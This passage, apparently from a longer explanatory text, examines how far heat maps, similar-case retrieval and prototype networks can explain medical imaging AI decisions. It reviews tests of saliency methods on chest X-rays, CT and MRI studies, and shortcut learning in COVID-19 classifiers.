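Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image, so hiding one patch at a time doesn't reveal them. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding part of such a photograph leaves the rest sepia. The medical equivalent is a model that responds to the overall contrast of images from a portable X-ray machine. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* lists portable imaging among the known shortcuts of models for pneumonia and COVID-19.

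Chapagai and colleagues measured how closely the methods agreed. For each flagged finding, they calculated how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, then correlated the methods' results across X-rays. A correlation of 1 would mean two methods ranked the X-rays identically. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME correlated with them at only 0.06 to 0.45. For the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other, but Grad-CAM differed from both.

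When two maps differ greatly, the radiologists' review recommends asking the vendor about the discrepancy, looking at validation data and judging the case independently. It advises against choosing the map that fits clinical intuition. A doctor who did so would always end up with a map that seemed to confirm the diagnosis.

### From a coarse grid to a smooth picture

Heat maps from CAM and Grad-CAM look more detailed than they are. If the last feature maps are seven cells by seven and the X-ray is 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm wide. One cell near the top of the lung could contain the lung's edge, the air beyond it, parts of several ribs and the tip of a chest drain. The software stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and blends neighbouring values, which turns the squares into a smooth patch whose curved outline doesn't trace anything in the patient's chest.

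A 14 by 14 grid would reduce the width of each cell to 2.5 cm, which is still coarse. Such maps typically cover medical images of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so each cell would cover roughly 20,000 pixels. Zhou and colleagues obtained finer grids by removing some of a network's later layers. The resulting maps located objects better, but classification usually became slightly worse.

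Occlusion can produce a finer map but requires many more calculations. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues, 2022) describes covering a lung CT scan one small block at a time. If the scan measures 128 points in each direction and each block measures four, the model must run 32,768 times.

How the software displays the numbers also changes the heat map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses two styles, one that ignores minus signs and one that gives positive and negative values different colours. In the four-cell example, ignoring the minus signs would make the normal lung markings look like weak evidence for a pneumothorax, while using two colours would correctly show them as evidence against it.

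Software also commonly stretches each map to fill the whole colour scale, so the strongest area is always red. A map with values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 then looks identical to one with 0.8, 0, 0 and 0. A patch can be as red for a patient with a score of 0.05 as for one with a score of 0.97, so its colour does not indicate the model's confidence.

Other adjustments affect how large the highlighted area looks. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes capping the largest values at the 99th percentile, so that a few extreme pixels don't make everything else look faint. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) discusses the cut-off below which a display shows nothing. Zhou and colleagues drew boxes around objects by keeping areas above 20% of the map's maximum, while Selvaraju and colleagues used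 15%. A lower cut-off can produce a larger box from the same map.

The colours have no fixed meaning. In one illustration by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks the evidence for "cat" in some panels and blue marks it in others. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) notes that the common scale from red through green to blue interferes with the colours of the image and leaves unimportant areas visible, which can attract attention. On a chest X-ray, the overlay might also cover a thin line that the radiologist needs to see, so the radiologist should be able to switch the overlay off.

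In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a model that diagnoses a muscle disease, radiologists complained of "very broad and generic" highlights and misaligned colour scales. To read a heat map properly, a clinician needs to know the method used to make it, the grid size, any baseline, the colour scale and whether the display includes evidence against the finding. A hospital can ask the manufacturer for this information.

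### The interpretability gap

Even a sharp, well-labelled map would show only where the model's evidence was. The red patch over the injured patient's lung might reflect the lung's edge, the dark area beyond it, the missing lung markings, a fold of skin or the drain. The map doesn't show which of these mattered, so the doctor has to supply the reason. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, who study AI in medicine, call this the *interpretability gap*.

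When readers explain for themselves why a heat map highlights an area, they are likely to choose a reason that makes the model look good. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) describes a form of confirmation bias in which people tend to assume that the model used the feature they consider important. A radiologist who sees the lung's edge under the red patch will probably assume that the model used that edge.

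*Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that different readers may also supply different reasons. It adds that software can draw a map for any diagnosis, including wrong ones, but normally shows only the map for the predicted diagnosis. If the maps for pneumothorax and for fluid around the lung were identical, the highlighted place couldn't explain why the model chose one over the other, and a doctor who saw only the pneumothorax map wouldn't know the two maps matched.

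*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares heat maps with the way doctors read images. A doctor finds the important features, identifies what is abnormal about them, and then reasons from them to a diagnosis. A heat map helps locate the features but doesn't describe what is abnormal about them or explain how they lead to a diagnosis. After working with 30 neurosurgeons and evaluating 16 heat map methods, Jin and colleagues judged the methods easy to understand but only partly relevant to clinical decisions.

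Gandomkar and colleagues tested whether radiologists describe the areas in a heat map consistently. They showed 36 radiologists CT images from 20 people, together with occlusion maps from an AI that detects lung cancer. Ten of the people had cancer, and the AI was wrong about five of the 20. The radiologists marked areas and described them in their own words, producing 1,009 descriptions of 41 areas. They agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five areas (12%).

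The 12% figure overstates the disagreement. Average agreement was between 50% and 72%, depending on the type of case, so the 12% apparently counts only areas where agreement was almost complete. These areas seem to have been mostly normal structures such as blood vessels. The radiologists also typed free text during a conference and chose which areas to mark, so some differences may reflect wording or effort.

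The AI in the study wrongly called three harmless cases malignant. In each case, at least 19 radiologists described the marked area as a nodule. They also used worrying terms such as "lobulated" more often for these cases than for the harmless ones the AI got right. The map led them to a real nodule but didn't help them see that the AI was wrong about cancer.

The instructions may have widened the gap. Gandomkar and colleagues told the radiologists that the colours showed low to high probability of abnormality, but an occlusion map shows how much the malignancy score changes when a block of the image is hidden. A normal blood vessel could therefore be red because the AI used it for comparison or mistook it for a nodule.

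Developers also have to infer what a network used in the areas a heat map highlights. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions received positive credit and the interiors negative credit, so they inferred that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. That is reasonable, but the map can't show whether the network used the boundary's shape, its sharpness or its contrast with the surrounding tissue. They acknowledge that their method does not address how features interact or what logic the network follows.

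### Highlights in the wrong place

Defenders of heat maps can reply that knowing which part of the image influenced the model is sometimes enough. If the red patch lies over a text label in the corner of the X-ray, the doctor can tell that the model didn't find a sign of pneumothorax there, because a label can't show one. The radiologists' review calls it a red flag when a model focuses on the wrong part of the image, however accurate the model is overall.

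Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using photographs from an image search, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. They checked the photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. The heat map suggested that the network was using gender as a shortcut, and the count and the retraining gave good reason to believe it.

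Medical models can have similar problems. Borra and colleagues list surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts among the things that heat maps highlight. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from cases that *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, had classified correctly, and saw attention to artefacts in 9% of them. All 100 cases would count as successes in an accuracy figure. But the clinicians judged coarse maps by eye, so in some of those nine cases the model's result may not have depended on the artefact.

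A map that looks normal is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) notes that heat maps can reveal shortcuts but are limited in detecting models that have learned them. People also don't always recognise from a heat map that an AI has relied on something it shouldn't have, such as an image's caption, according to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024).

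It is particularly hard to tell from a heat map that a model is responding to a chest drain, because the drain lies inside the chest, often close to where the air was. In the patient whose lung has expanded again, such a model could produce a red patch over the top of the lung, where a doctor would expect a pneumothorax. With cells 5 cm wide, the map couldn't separate the tube from the tissue around it. The doctor would do better to switch off the overlay and look for the lung's edge on the X-ray.

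## Testing whether a heat map can vouch for a decision

The red patch over the injured patient's left lung is where a doctor would expect a pneumothorax. Whether that supports the flag depends on how such maps perform in tests. Researchers have tested them in four main ways.

| Test | What the testers do | What they hope to find |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambling | Replace the model's learned weights with random numbers | The map changes |
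| Localisation | Compare the map with a radiologist's outline of the lesion | The map marks the lesion |
| Stability | Train the model again from a different starting point | The map stays much the same |
| Error detection | Compare the maps of correct and wrong results | The maps of wrong results look different |

A method can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. If a model relies on chest drains, a faithful map would highlight the drain and would change if someone scrambled the weights, but it would often fail the localisation test because radiologists outline the air, not the tube. Now suppose software ignores the model and traces every sharp edge in the X-ray. It would often mark the edge of a collapsed lung and would draw the same map however often the developer retrained the model, but it would fail the scrambling test.

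Even a map that passes the first three tests can accompany a false alarm. If the model mistakes a fold of skin for the lung's edge, a faithful map highlights the fold, which may lie where a real edge would be.

### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the scrambling test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't be explaining anything the network learned. They took a network trained on everyday photographs and randomised its last layer, then the earlier layers as well, working back to the first, and drew a new map after each step.

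Grad-CAM maps and plain gradient maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from *guided backpropagation*, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same even after every layer had been randomized. In maps from integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost any relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. A viewer could easily miss this change on a display that ignores minus signs.

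In a second experiment, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, and the team warned that an analyst could mistake the integrated gradients maps for those of a network trained on the correct labels.

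The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. In pneumothorax, the sign a doctor looks for is an edge, so a map could look excellent on these patients even if it only traced edges.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the scrambling test on chest X-rays with eight heat-map methods. A method passed if scrambling the network changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray typically would. Five methods failed on X-rays from a pneumothorax collection, and two failed on those from a pneumonia collection.

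Grad-CAM passed on both collections, as it had in 2018, and so did guided backpropagation, which had failed that year. The two studies used different images and compared the maps in different ways, so a manufacturer's statement that its maps "pass the sanity checks" means little unless the hospital knows which checks were run and on which model. The test is also easy to pass for the wrong reasons. Software that coloured the image at random would pass, because its map would change every time.

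### Marking the lesion

Arun and colleagues also checked whether the maps marked the disease by comparing each map with the outlines radiologists had drawn. They scored the match by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 if the map's strongest pixels cover the whole lesion and nothing else. For comparison, they averaged the outlines from all the other patients into a fixed picture of where the disease usually appears, and they trained separate networks to locate it.

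| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed picture, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI located disease better than the fixed picture, which was the same for every patient, and it did so for both diseases. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but assembles its map from whole regions of the image. It was also one of the two methods that failed the scrambling test on both collections. Grad-CAM passed that test but located pneumothoraces no better than the fixed picture.

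A low localisation score may mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that the map correctly shows the model using something outside the outline. The test can't distinguish between the two. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, much of which may lie outside the marked air. To show where the disease is, they recommend using a network trained for that task. A doctor who sees an outline on the screen should therefore find out whether it comes from such a network or from a heat map.

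The best-known comparison of heat maps with human readers is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, which used chest X-rays from Stanford. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines, and another marked the same X-rays as a human benchmark. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the study covered seven methods and ten conditions, and the heat maps consistently did worse than the radiologists.

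Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. It located findings better when the model was more confident, so a well-placed map may partly repeat the information in the model's confidence score. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, the researchers concluded that heat maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

In a November 2026 study, Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM maps on 520 findings from the same benchmark. They counted a hit if the map's strongest point fell inside the reference outline. The convolutional network scored 57.5% and the vision transformer 38.1%. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point landed inside a colleague's outline 88.8% of the time.

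Hit rates for individual findings varied widely around the average. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, the convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time, but an enlarged heart is a big target near the middle of the image. On X-rays from Vietnam, the same network's maps hit thickening of the lining around the lungs only 5.3% of the time. The transformer's maps never hit a pneumothorax on X-rays from the training hospital.

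### Getting the same map twice

To test stability, Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice and compared the two sets of heat maps on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no structural similarity. For pneumothorax, XRAI scored highest, at 0.64, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several slightly noisy copies of the image, scored lowest, at 0.18. Two networks trained to outline the pneumothorax itself scored 0.98. When the two classifiers also had different designs, no heat map method reached 0.5. For pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.84 with two networks of the same design, slightly above the 0.80 scored by a detector built for the task.

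A good map may not be stable. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different things, one on the lung's edge and the other on the drain, and faithful maps of the two should then differ. An edge detector would be perfectly stable because its output doesn't depend on the network. XRAI had the best stability but failed the scrambling test, and that combination is therefore a reason for suspicion.

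Stability still matters when a hospital updates its software. The new version may give the injured patient the same score of 0.83 but show the red patch in a different place, even though the patient hasn't changed. The doctor then can't treat either patch as a settled explanation of why such patients score highly.

### Looking for wrong results at three sites

A doctor who uses a heat map as a safeguard expects it to look odd when the result is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from hospitals not used in training, which by their account nobody had done before. They trained two models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on 25,554 other X-rays from NIH, Stanford and a pair of Hanoi hospitals treated as one site. Each model made 303,768 decisions, each about one finding on one X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were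 false alarms, depending on the model and the site, which gave the researchers many errors to examine.

They measured how strongly each map concentrates on the chest with a ratio called *anatomical enrichment*:

enrichment = share of the map's credit that falls on the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the picture and receives 96% of the credit, enrichment is 1.6. A map that spreads credit evenly over the whole picture has an enrichment of 1. On each X-ray, software outlined the chest, including the lungs, the heart and a small margin. Nearly everything radiologists had marked as abnormal lay inside that outline.

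The convolutional network's maps almost always highlighted the chest. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct flags and false alarms. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing correct flags from false alarms by enrichment alone, and the change when the team added enrichment to an error detector that already used the model's confidence.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
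|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, enrichment alone | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change from adding it to confidence | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Vision transformer, enrichment alone | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Change from adding it to confidence | +0.0002 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

The detector combined two signals: how far the score was from the threshold and how closely it agreed with the score for the mirror image. The team fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients and then applied it to everyone else, as a manufacturer might before shipping a product. For flags, enrichment never improved the AUROC by more than 0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the results rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

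In Hanoi, the addition made the convolutional network's detector worse. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often, so the detector had learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such flags were right more often. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction as Grad-CAM maps, so the reversal wasn't specific to one method.

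A change in the mix of findings could produce such a reversal. Suppose flags for an enlarged heart usually come with concentrated maps and flags for scarring with more diffuse ones. At one hospital, 30% of the heart flags and 40% of the scarring flags are correct. At another, the figures are 60% and 30%. Flags with concentrated maps would tend to be correct less often than the rest at the first hospital and more often at the second, even if concentration did nothing to separate correct flags from incorrect ones within either diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues think much of their reversal arose this way, because enrichment was nearly useless when they looked at one finding at a time.

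A hospital could try to solve the problem by fitting the detector on its own labelled cases. Chapagai and colleagues tried this, and it still didn't improve the detection of false alarms. It helped somewhat with missed findings, raising the AUROC by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. A missed finding often had a concentrated map because the model had detected some evidence of it, but not enough to reach the threshold. They would rather use the labelled cases to choose better thresholds.

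Both models passed the scrambling test. When the team randomised the final layer, the correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. So the maps depended on what the models had learned, but they still gave almost no useful warning of false alarms. This makes sense if a confident false alarm comes from something in the chest that the model treats as strong evidence, because a faithful map would then highlight the chest.

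The study has limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. The NIH labels came from old radiology reports, so some of the apparent false alarms in that dataset were probably real findings. Only 16 of the Stanford X-rays showed a pneumothorax, too few for firm conclusions about that condition. To limit computation, the team calculated LIME and SHAP maps for only some of the X-rays. It also didn't try methods designed for transformers.

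The most important limit is that enrichment is a crude summary. It measures whether a map lies on the chest, so a map centred on a chest drain or a fold of skin would score well. The study had no human readers, so it can't rule out that radiologists would catch some errors by noticing, for example, that the red patch covers a drain. It is still strong evidence against letting software or a hurried doctor accept a flag because the map is in roughly the right part of the body.

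### What maps revealed about COVID-19 models

Heat maps have a better record as a tool for developers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt the kind of model that several groups had proposed early in the pandemic for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Developers had typically taken the X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis.

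The team's models did very well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out why, the researchers made maps with a version of integrated gradients that uses many X-rays as baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the two sources. Others highlighted arrows, the borders of the image, the diaphragm or the shoulders.

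To test what the maps suggested, the researchers swapped the side markers between X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The swap multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and cut them to less than a two-hundredth for the infected one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that editing alone was very unlikely to cause changes this large. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in images from the COVID-19 source, also raised the odds.

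When a journal published the paper, the team's computer science school warned that such shortcuts could lead to misdiagnosis in clinics (Allen School, 2021). DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to examine a model with explanation methods before anyone uses it on patients.

Their success depended on advantages that a doctor with one patient doesn't have. They could compare maps from many patients, they knew how the two sources differed, and they could edit the X-rays and rerun the model. The main shortcut was also easy to recognise because it lay outside the body. A doctor who saw only one of the maps that highlighted the lungs would have had no reason to suspect the model.

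### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Other shortcuts have no obvious place on a heat map. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed through the chest from front to back or back to front, even at new hospitals. If more men than women in the data had COVID-19, a model could improve its score by recognising men. A map might highlight the chest wall, and a doctor who wasn't thinking about sex would probably look there for a medical reason. Testing at a new hospital might not reveal the problem either if men were more often infected there too.

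The team didn't show that its own models used sex in this way, so this is evidence only of what maps could miss. But the researchers doubted maps enough to also train a separate network to redraw X-rays of uninfected patients to resemble those of infected patients, and the reverse. They expected the redrawn images to reveal a wider range of differences than maps could. The network changed the brightness of the lungs, as real disease would, but also the side markers and the image borders. A map can indicate that a border mattered, while a redrawn image also shows how it would have to change.

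Arun and colleagues point out that low lung volumes can also suggest that a patient is in hospital and therefore more likely to have pneumonia. Like the look of a portable X-ray, low lung volumes aren't confined to one spot in the image. Chapagai and colleagues cite earlier work for the related point that a plausible heat map may not reveal why a model does badly on new data. Their own results fit this, since most false alarms had maps as plausible as those for correct flags.

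### Studies that favour heat maps

Some studies report much better results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, errors fell from roughly 30 per reader to one, and reading took about 25% less time. The strongest point of the map fell on the lesion in 91% of cases, far more often than in the X-ray studies.

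The design leaves other explanations for the improvement. The radiologists always saw the map on their second look at an image, and people tend to be faster and more accurate the second time. The study doesn't describe any reading in which they saw the AI's answer without a map, so the answer alone might have helped them just as much. The images also came from only 24 patients, so a radiologist who recognised a cancer in one image may have found it easier to recognise in the next.

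The study also can't show whether maps expose errors, because the model made only seven mistakes on its 912 test images. If an AI is right more than 99% of the time, readers who follow it without thinking will do very well, and so will readers who trust its maps.

*PulmoX-Net*, the chest X-ray study in which clinicians reviewed 100 maps, has a similar weakness because all the maps came from correct results. The clinicians judged that 95% of the maps corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality, and gave an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. If the team had mixed in maps from wrong results without telling the clinicians which were which, the ratings could have shown whether correct results get more plausible maps than wrong ones. The evidence from NIH, Stanford and Hanoi suggests that maps from wrong results might well have scored about as high.

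A bad map can also make users distrust an accurate model. The muscle disease model in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* was 94.8% accurate on MRI scans. Seven radiologists, mostly residents and clinical researchers, looked at its maps for five images. Afterwards, five said they distrusted the model and the other two leaned towards distrust. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas.

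They had good reason to distrust the maps. On average, only 30% of the highlighting fell on the muscle that a senior radiologist had outlined, and in one image the figure was 6%. The researchers also blurred the images step by step, starting with either the most or the least highlighted pixels. If the maps had been faithful, blurring the highlighted pixels first should have lowered the model's confidence much faster. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average difference was 0.002. (Individual images ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the map mattered for some patients and was backwards for others.)

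The heat maps did not show how accurate the model was, so they are not a reason to distrust its diagnoses. A better reason for caution is that the team measured the 94.8% by repeatedly splitting a single collection of 1,371 images and did not test the model at another hospital.

### On the lesion, off the lesion or spread out

A doctor can draw only modest conclusions from one patient's heat map. If the red patch lies on a lesion, the map may have helped the doctor notice it, but the lesion still has to be convincing without the overlay. The patch cannot replace a visible lung edge, and it does not change the injured patient's 81% chance of pneumothorax.

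When a heat map highlights the wrong place, the model may have flagged the X-ray for the wrong reasons, but this is only weak evidence that the patient is healthy. At Stanford, the strongest point of the convolutional network's map missed the lesion in about three of ten cases where the network had correctly flagged a finding. The doctor should therefore not dismiss a flag just because the map highlights the shoulder or a letter in the corner. Instead, the doctor should reread the whole X-ray, including the areas the map left dark, and give the model's score less weight if nothing else supports the diagnosis.

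Sometimes the colour is spread over most of the picture. This was common with Grad-CAM on the vision transformer, where between 21% and 51% of flags, depending on the site and on whether the flag was right, had maps less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be. This may usually happen because the method is poorly suited to the model's design. The model may also have responded to something spread across the image, such as the overall contrast. A diffuse map doesn't mean the model was unsure, and the doctor can set it aside and work from the score, the X-ray and the patient.

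Heat maps are more useful when a hospital collects them. A red patch over one patient's chest drain may be a coincidence of the map's coarse grid. If the patch falls on the drain in dozens of patients whose lungs have already expanded, the hospital has a specific suspicion to send to the manufacturer, whose engineers can test it by erasing the drains from the images.

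## Comparing the image with other cases

A heat map can mark the top of the injured patient's lung without showing what the model detected there. Comparing the image with archived X-rays may help. If nearly all of the ten X-rays that the model treats as most similar show a chest drain, the doctor has a clue that the model may be responding to a drain.

How much a comparison with other cases explains a model's result depends on when the comparison happens. *Image retrieval* software searches an archive for similar images, usually after the model has produced its result. The retrieved cases then illustrate the result, but the search doesn't affect the score. A *prototype network* calculates its score by comparing the patient's image with *prototypes*, which are stored pieces of training images, so the comparison helps produce the result. Both may appear on the screen as a row of old cases beside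 the new one, so a hospital has to ask the manufacturer which kind it has bought.

Developers can also add prototypes to a finished model, but *OPAL* (2026) points out that these prototypes can't improve the features the model has already learned.

### How the search works

Retrieval software uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called a *feature vector*. It stores the vectors for the whole archive, calculates one for the new image and displays the cases with the nearest vectors. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

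cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching numbers) / (length of the first vector × length of the second)

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the patient's X-ray is represented by (3, 4) and an archived one by (4, 3), the products of their matching numbers add up to 24. Both vectors have a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. For an archived X-ray represented by (5, 0), the similarity is 15/25, or 0.6, so the first archived X-ray ranks higher.

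Developers can train a network specifically to search for similar images. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025) tested a Siemens product for lung diseases. The radiologist marks a region of a CT scan, and the software searches more than 800 cases covering 78 diagnoses. One of its training methods takes three images at a time, two of which belong together, and adjusts the network's weights so that it places those two closer to each other than to the third. The network may use anything in the images that helps with this task, including traces left by the scanner.

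"Similar" also means different things for different purposes. Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind the gap* that a radiologist making a diagnosis cares about the form of a lesion, while one monitoring treatment cares about how its size has changed. Current systems combine everything into one measure, and none lets the clinician choose what counts. Even two radiologists with the same purpose may disagree. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, one radiologist scored 53.2% of the retrieved chest CT scans 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity, and another scored 76.4% that high.

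A search for similar cases can help explain a diagnostic model's output only if it uses that model's own feature vectors, not those of a separate network. The nearest cases are then the images that the model represents most similarly to the patient's. An engineer who suspects that chest drains affect the results can erase the drain from the image and search again.

### Seven malignant cases out of ten

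Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole, and seven of the ten nearest cases in the archive are malignant. The chance that this mole is malignant is probably lower than 70%, because half of the cases in the archive are malignant, compared with 5% of the moles she photographs in her clinic.

Ten cases picked at random from this archive would include about five malignant ones, so the seven are only modest evidence. The odds of malignancy are 7 to 3 among the nearest cases and 1 to 1 in the archive as a whole:

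rough likelihood ratio = (7/3) / (1/1) = 2.33

Her prior odds are 5 to 95. Multiplying them by 2.33 gives about 11.7 to 95, a probability of 11%. If 70% of the archive were malignant, chance alone would produce seven out of ten, and the search would leave her estimate at 5%.

The 11% is uncertain because it is based on only ten cases. The 95% Wilson interval for seven out of ten runs from 40% to 89%, which corresponds to a probability between 3% and 30% that this mole is malignant. The calculation also treats the ten cases as a random sample of lesions that look like hers, which they may not be. A clinic could get a more reliable estimate by running the search on its own past patients and counting how often malignant and benign moles have seven malignant neighbours.

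If the archive of comparison cases is also the model's training set, the evidence from those cases overlaps with the model's score, so the clinician should not multiply the two likelihood ratios.

### Do similar cases help doctors?

In an early test, reported in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology residents, to diagnose images of pigmented skin lesions. Participants chose from seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from a neural network. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the network displayed a probability for each diagnosis, but did not improve when it displayed similar cases with known diagnoses. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds with the similar cases, compared with 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and opened fewer of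 the pictures as the test went on.

The display may explain why the retrieved images didn't help. For every lesion, it showed the four nearest images from each of the seven diagnoses. Because a melanoma and a harmless mole both came with four melanomas and four harmless moles, participants couldn't use the counts to tell them apart and had to compare up to 28 pictures by eye. Tschandl and colleagues accept that another kind of retrieval might still help.

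*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial with better results. The trial gave 36 radiologists MRI scans of lesions in and around the eye. Most had little or no experience with such scans. Each read eight cases, four with a retrieval tool and four without, and could use Google and reference websites throughout. They were right in 63.2% of readings without the tool and 73.6% with it, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Average reading time was almost the same.

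Rumberger and colleagues also report a larger gap, between 55.9% when readers used only ordinary reference sources and 70.6% when they used only the new tool. That comparison is less fair because radiologists without the tool often looked nothing up when they recognised the disease at once. They got about 80% of those cases right, so leaving them out lowers the figure for ordinary sources.

The tool may have worked because it suggested diseases the radiologists would not have thought of. It ranked up to 77 diseases by similarity, and the radiologists had to name a diagnosis themselves instead of choosing from seven options. The trial can't show whether the pictures added anything to the ranked list, because no group saw the list alone.

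Similar cases can also mislead. In three of the 48 cases, two of the three radiologists working without the tool were right, but none of the three using it were. These numbers are tiny, and some drops of this size would occur by chance. Still, Rumberger and colleagues warn that a reader may mistake a retrieved case for strong diagnostic evidence.

The Siemens tool has had only a small test. Two residents read the same 14 CT scans twice, six weeks apart, and made 10 correct diagnoses out of 28 without the tool and 13 with it. The published summary reports a larger rise, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the second figure comes from different patients. Neither result establishes a benefit. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) similarly judge the evidence for example-based explanations to be encouraging but fragile.

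### Calculating a score from prototypes

A prototype network starts like any convolutional network, by turning the image into a grid of feature values. Each cell of the grid represents one patch of the image and has its own feature vector. The network compares every patch with every prototype, which is the feature vector of a patch from a training image. It first calculates the squared distance, *d*, between the two vectors and then converts it into a similarity:

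similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Similarity is high when the distance is small and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The original design, *ProtoPNet*, keeps only the best match for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results to get *z*.

Suppose a small network that detects pneumothorax has two prototypes. One is the edge of a collapsed lung from an earlier patient, with the vector (5, 1.5). Its best match in the injured patient's X-ray is a patch at the top of the left lung with the vector (5, 1). The squared distance is 0² + 0.5² = 0.25, and the similarity is log(1.25/0.25), or 1.61. The other prototype shows normal lung markings, and its best match is less similar.

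| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Weight | Contribution to *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a collapsed lung | 0.25 | 1.61 | 1.5 | +2.41 |
| Normal lung markings | 1.00 | 0.69 | −1.2 | −0.83 |

The contributions add up to 1.58, which the usual formula turns into a score of 0.83. If no patch had resembled the first prototype at all, *z* would have been −0.83 and the score 0.30. The table therefore faithfully shows the last steps of the calculation, including the evidence against a pneumothorax that a Grad-CAM map leaves out.

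During training, the algorithm adjusts the prototypes together with the other weights, so that patches from images with the same diagnosis end up close to the same prototypes. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training image of that diagnosis, so the software has a picture to display.

### IAIA-BL and the case for interpretable models

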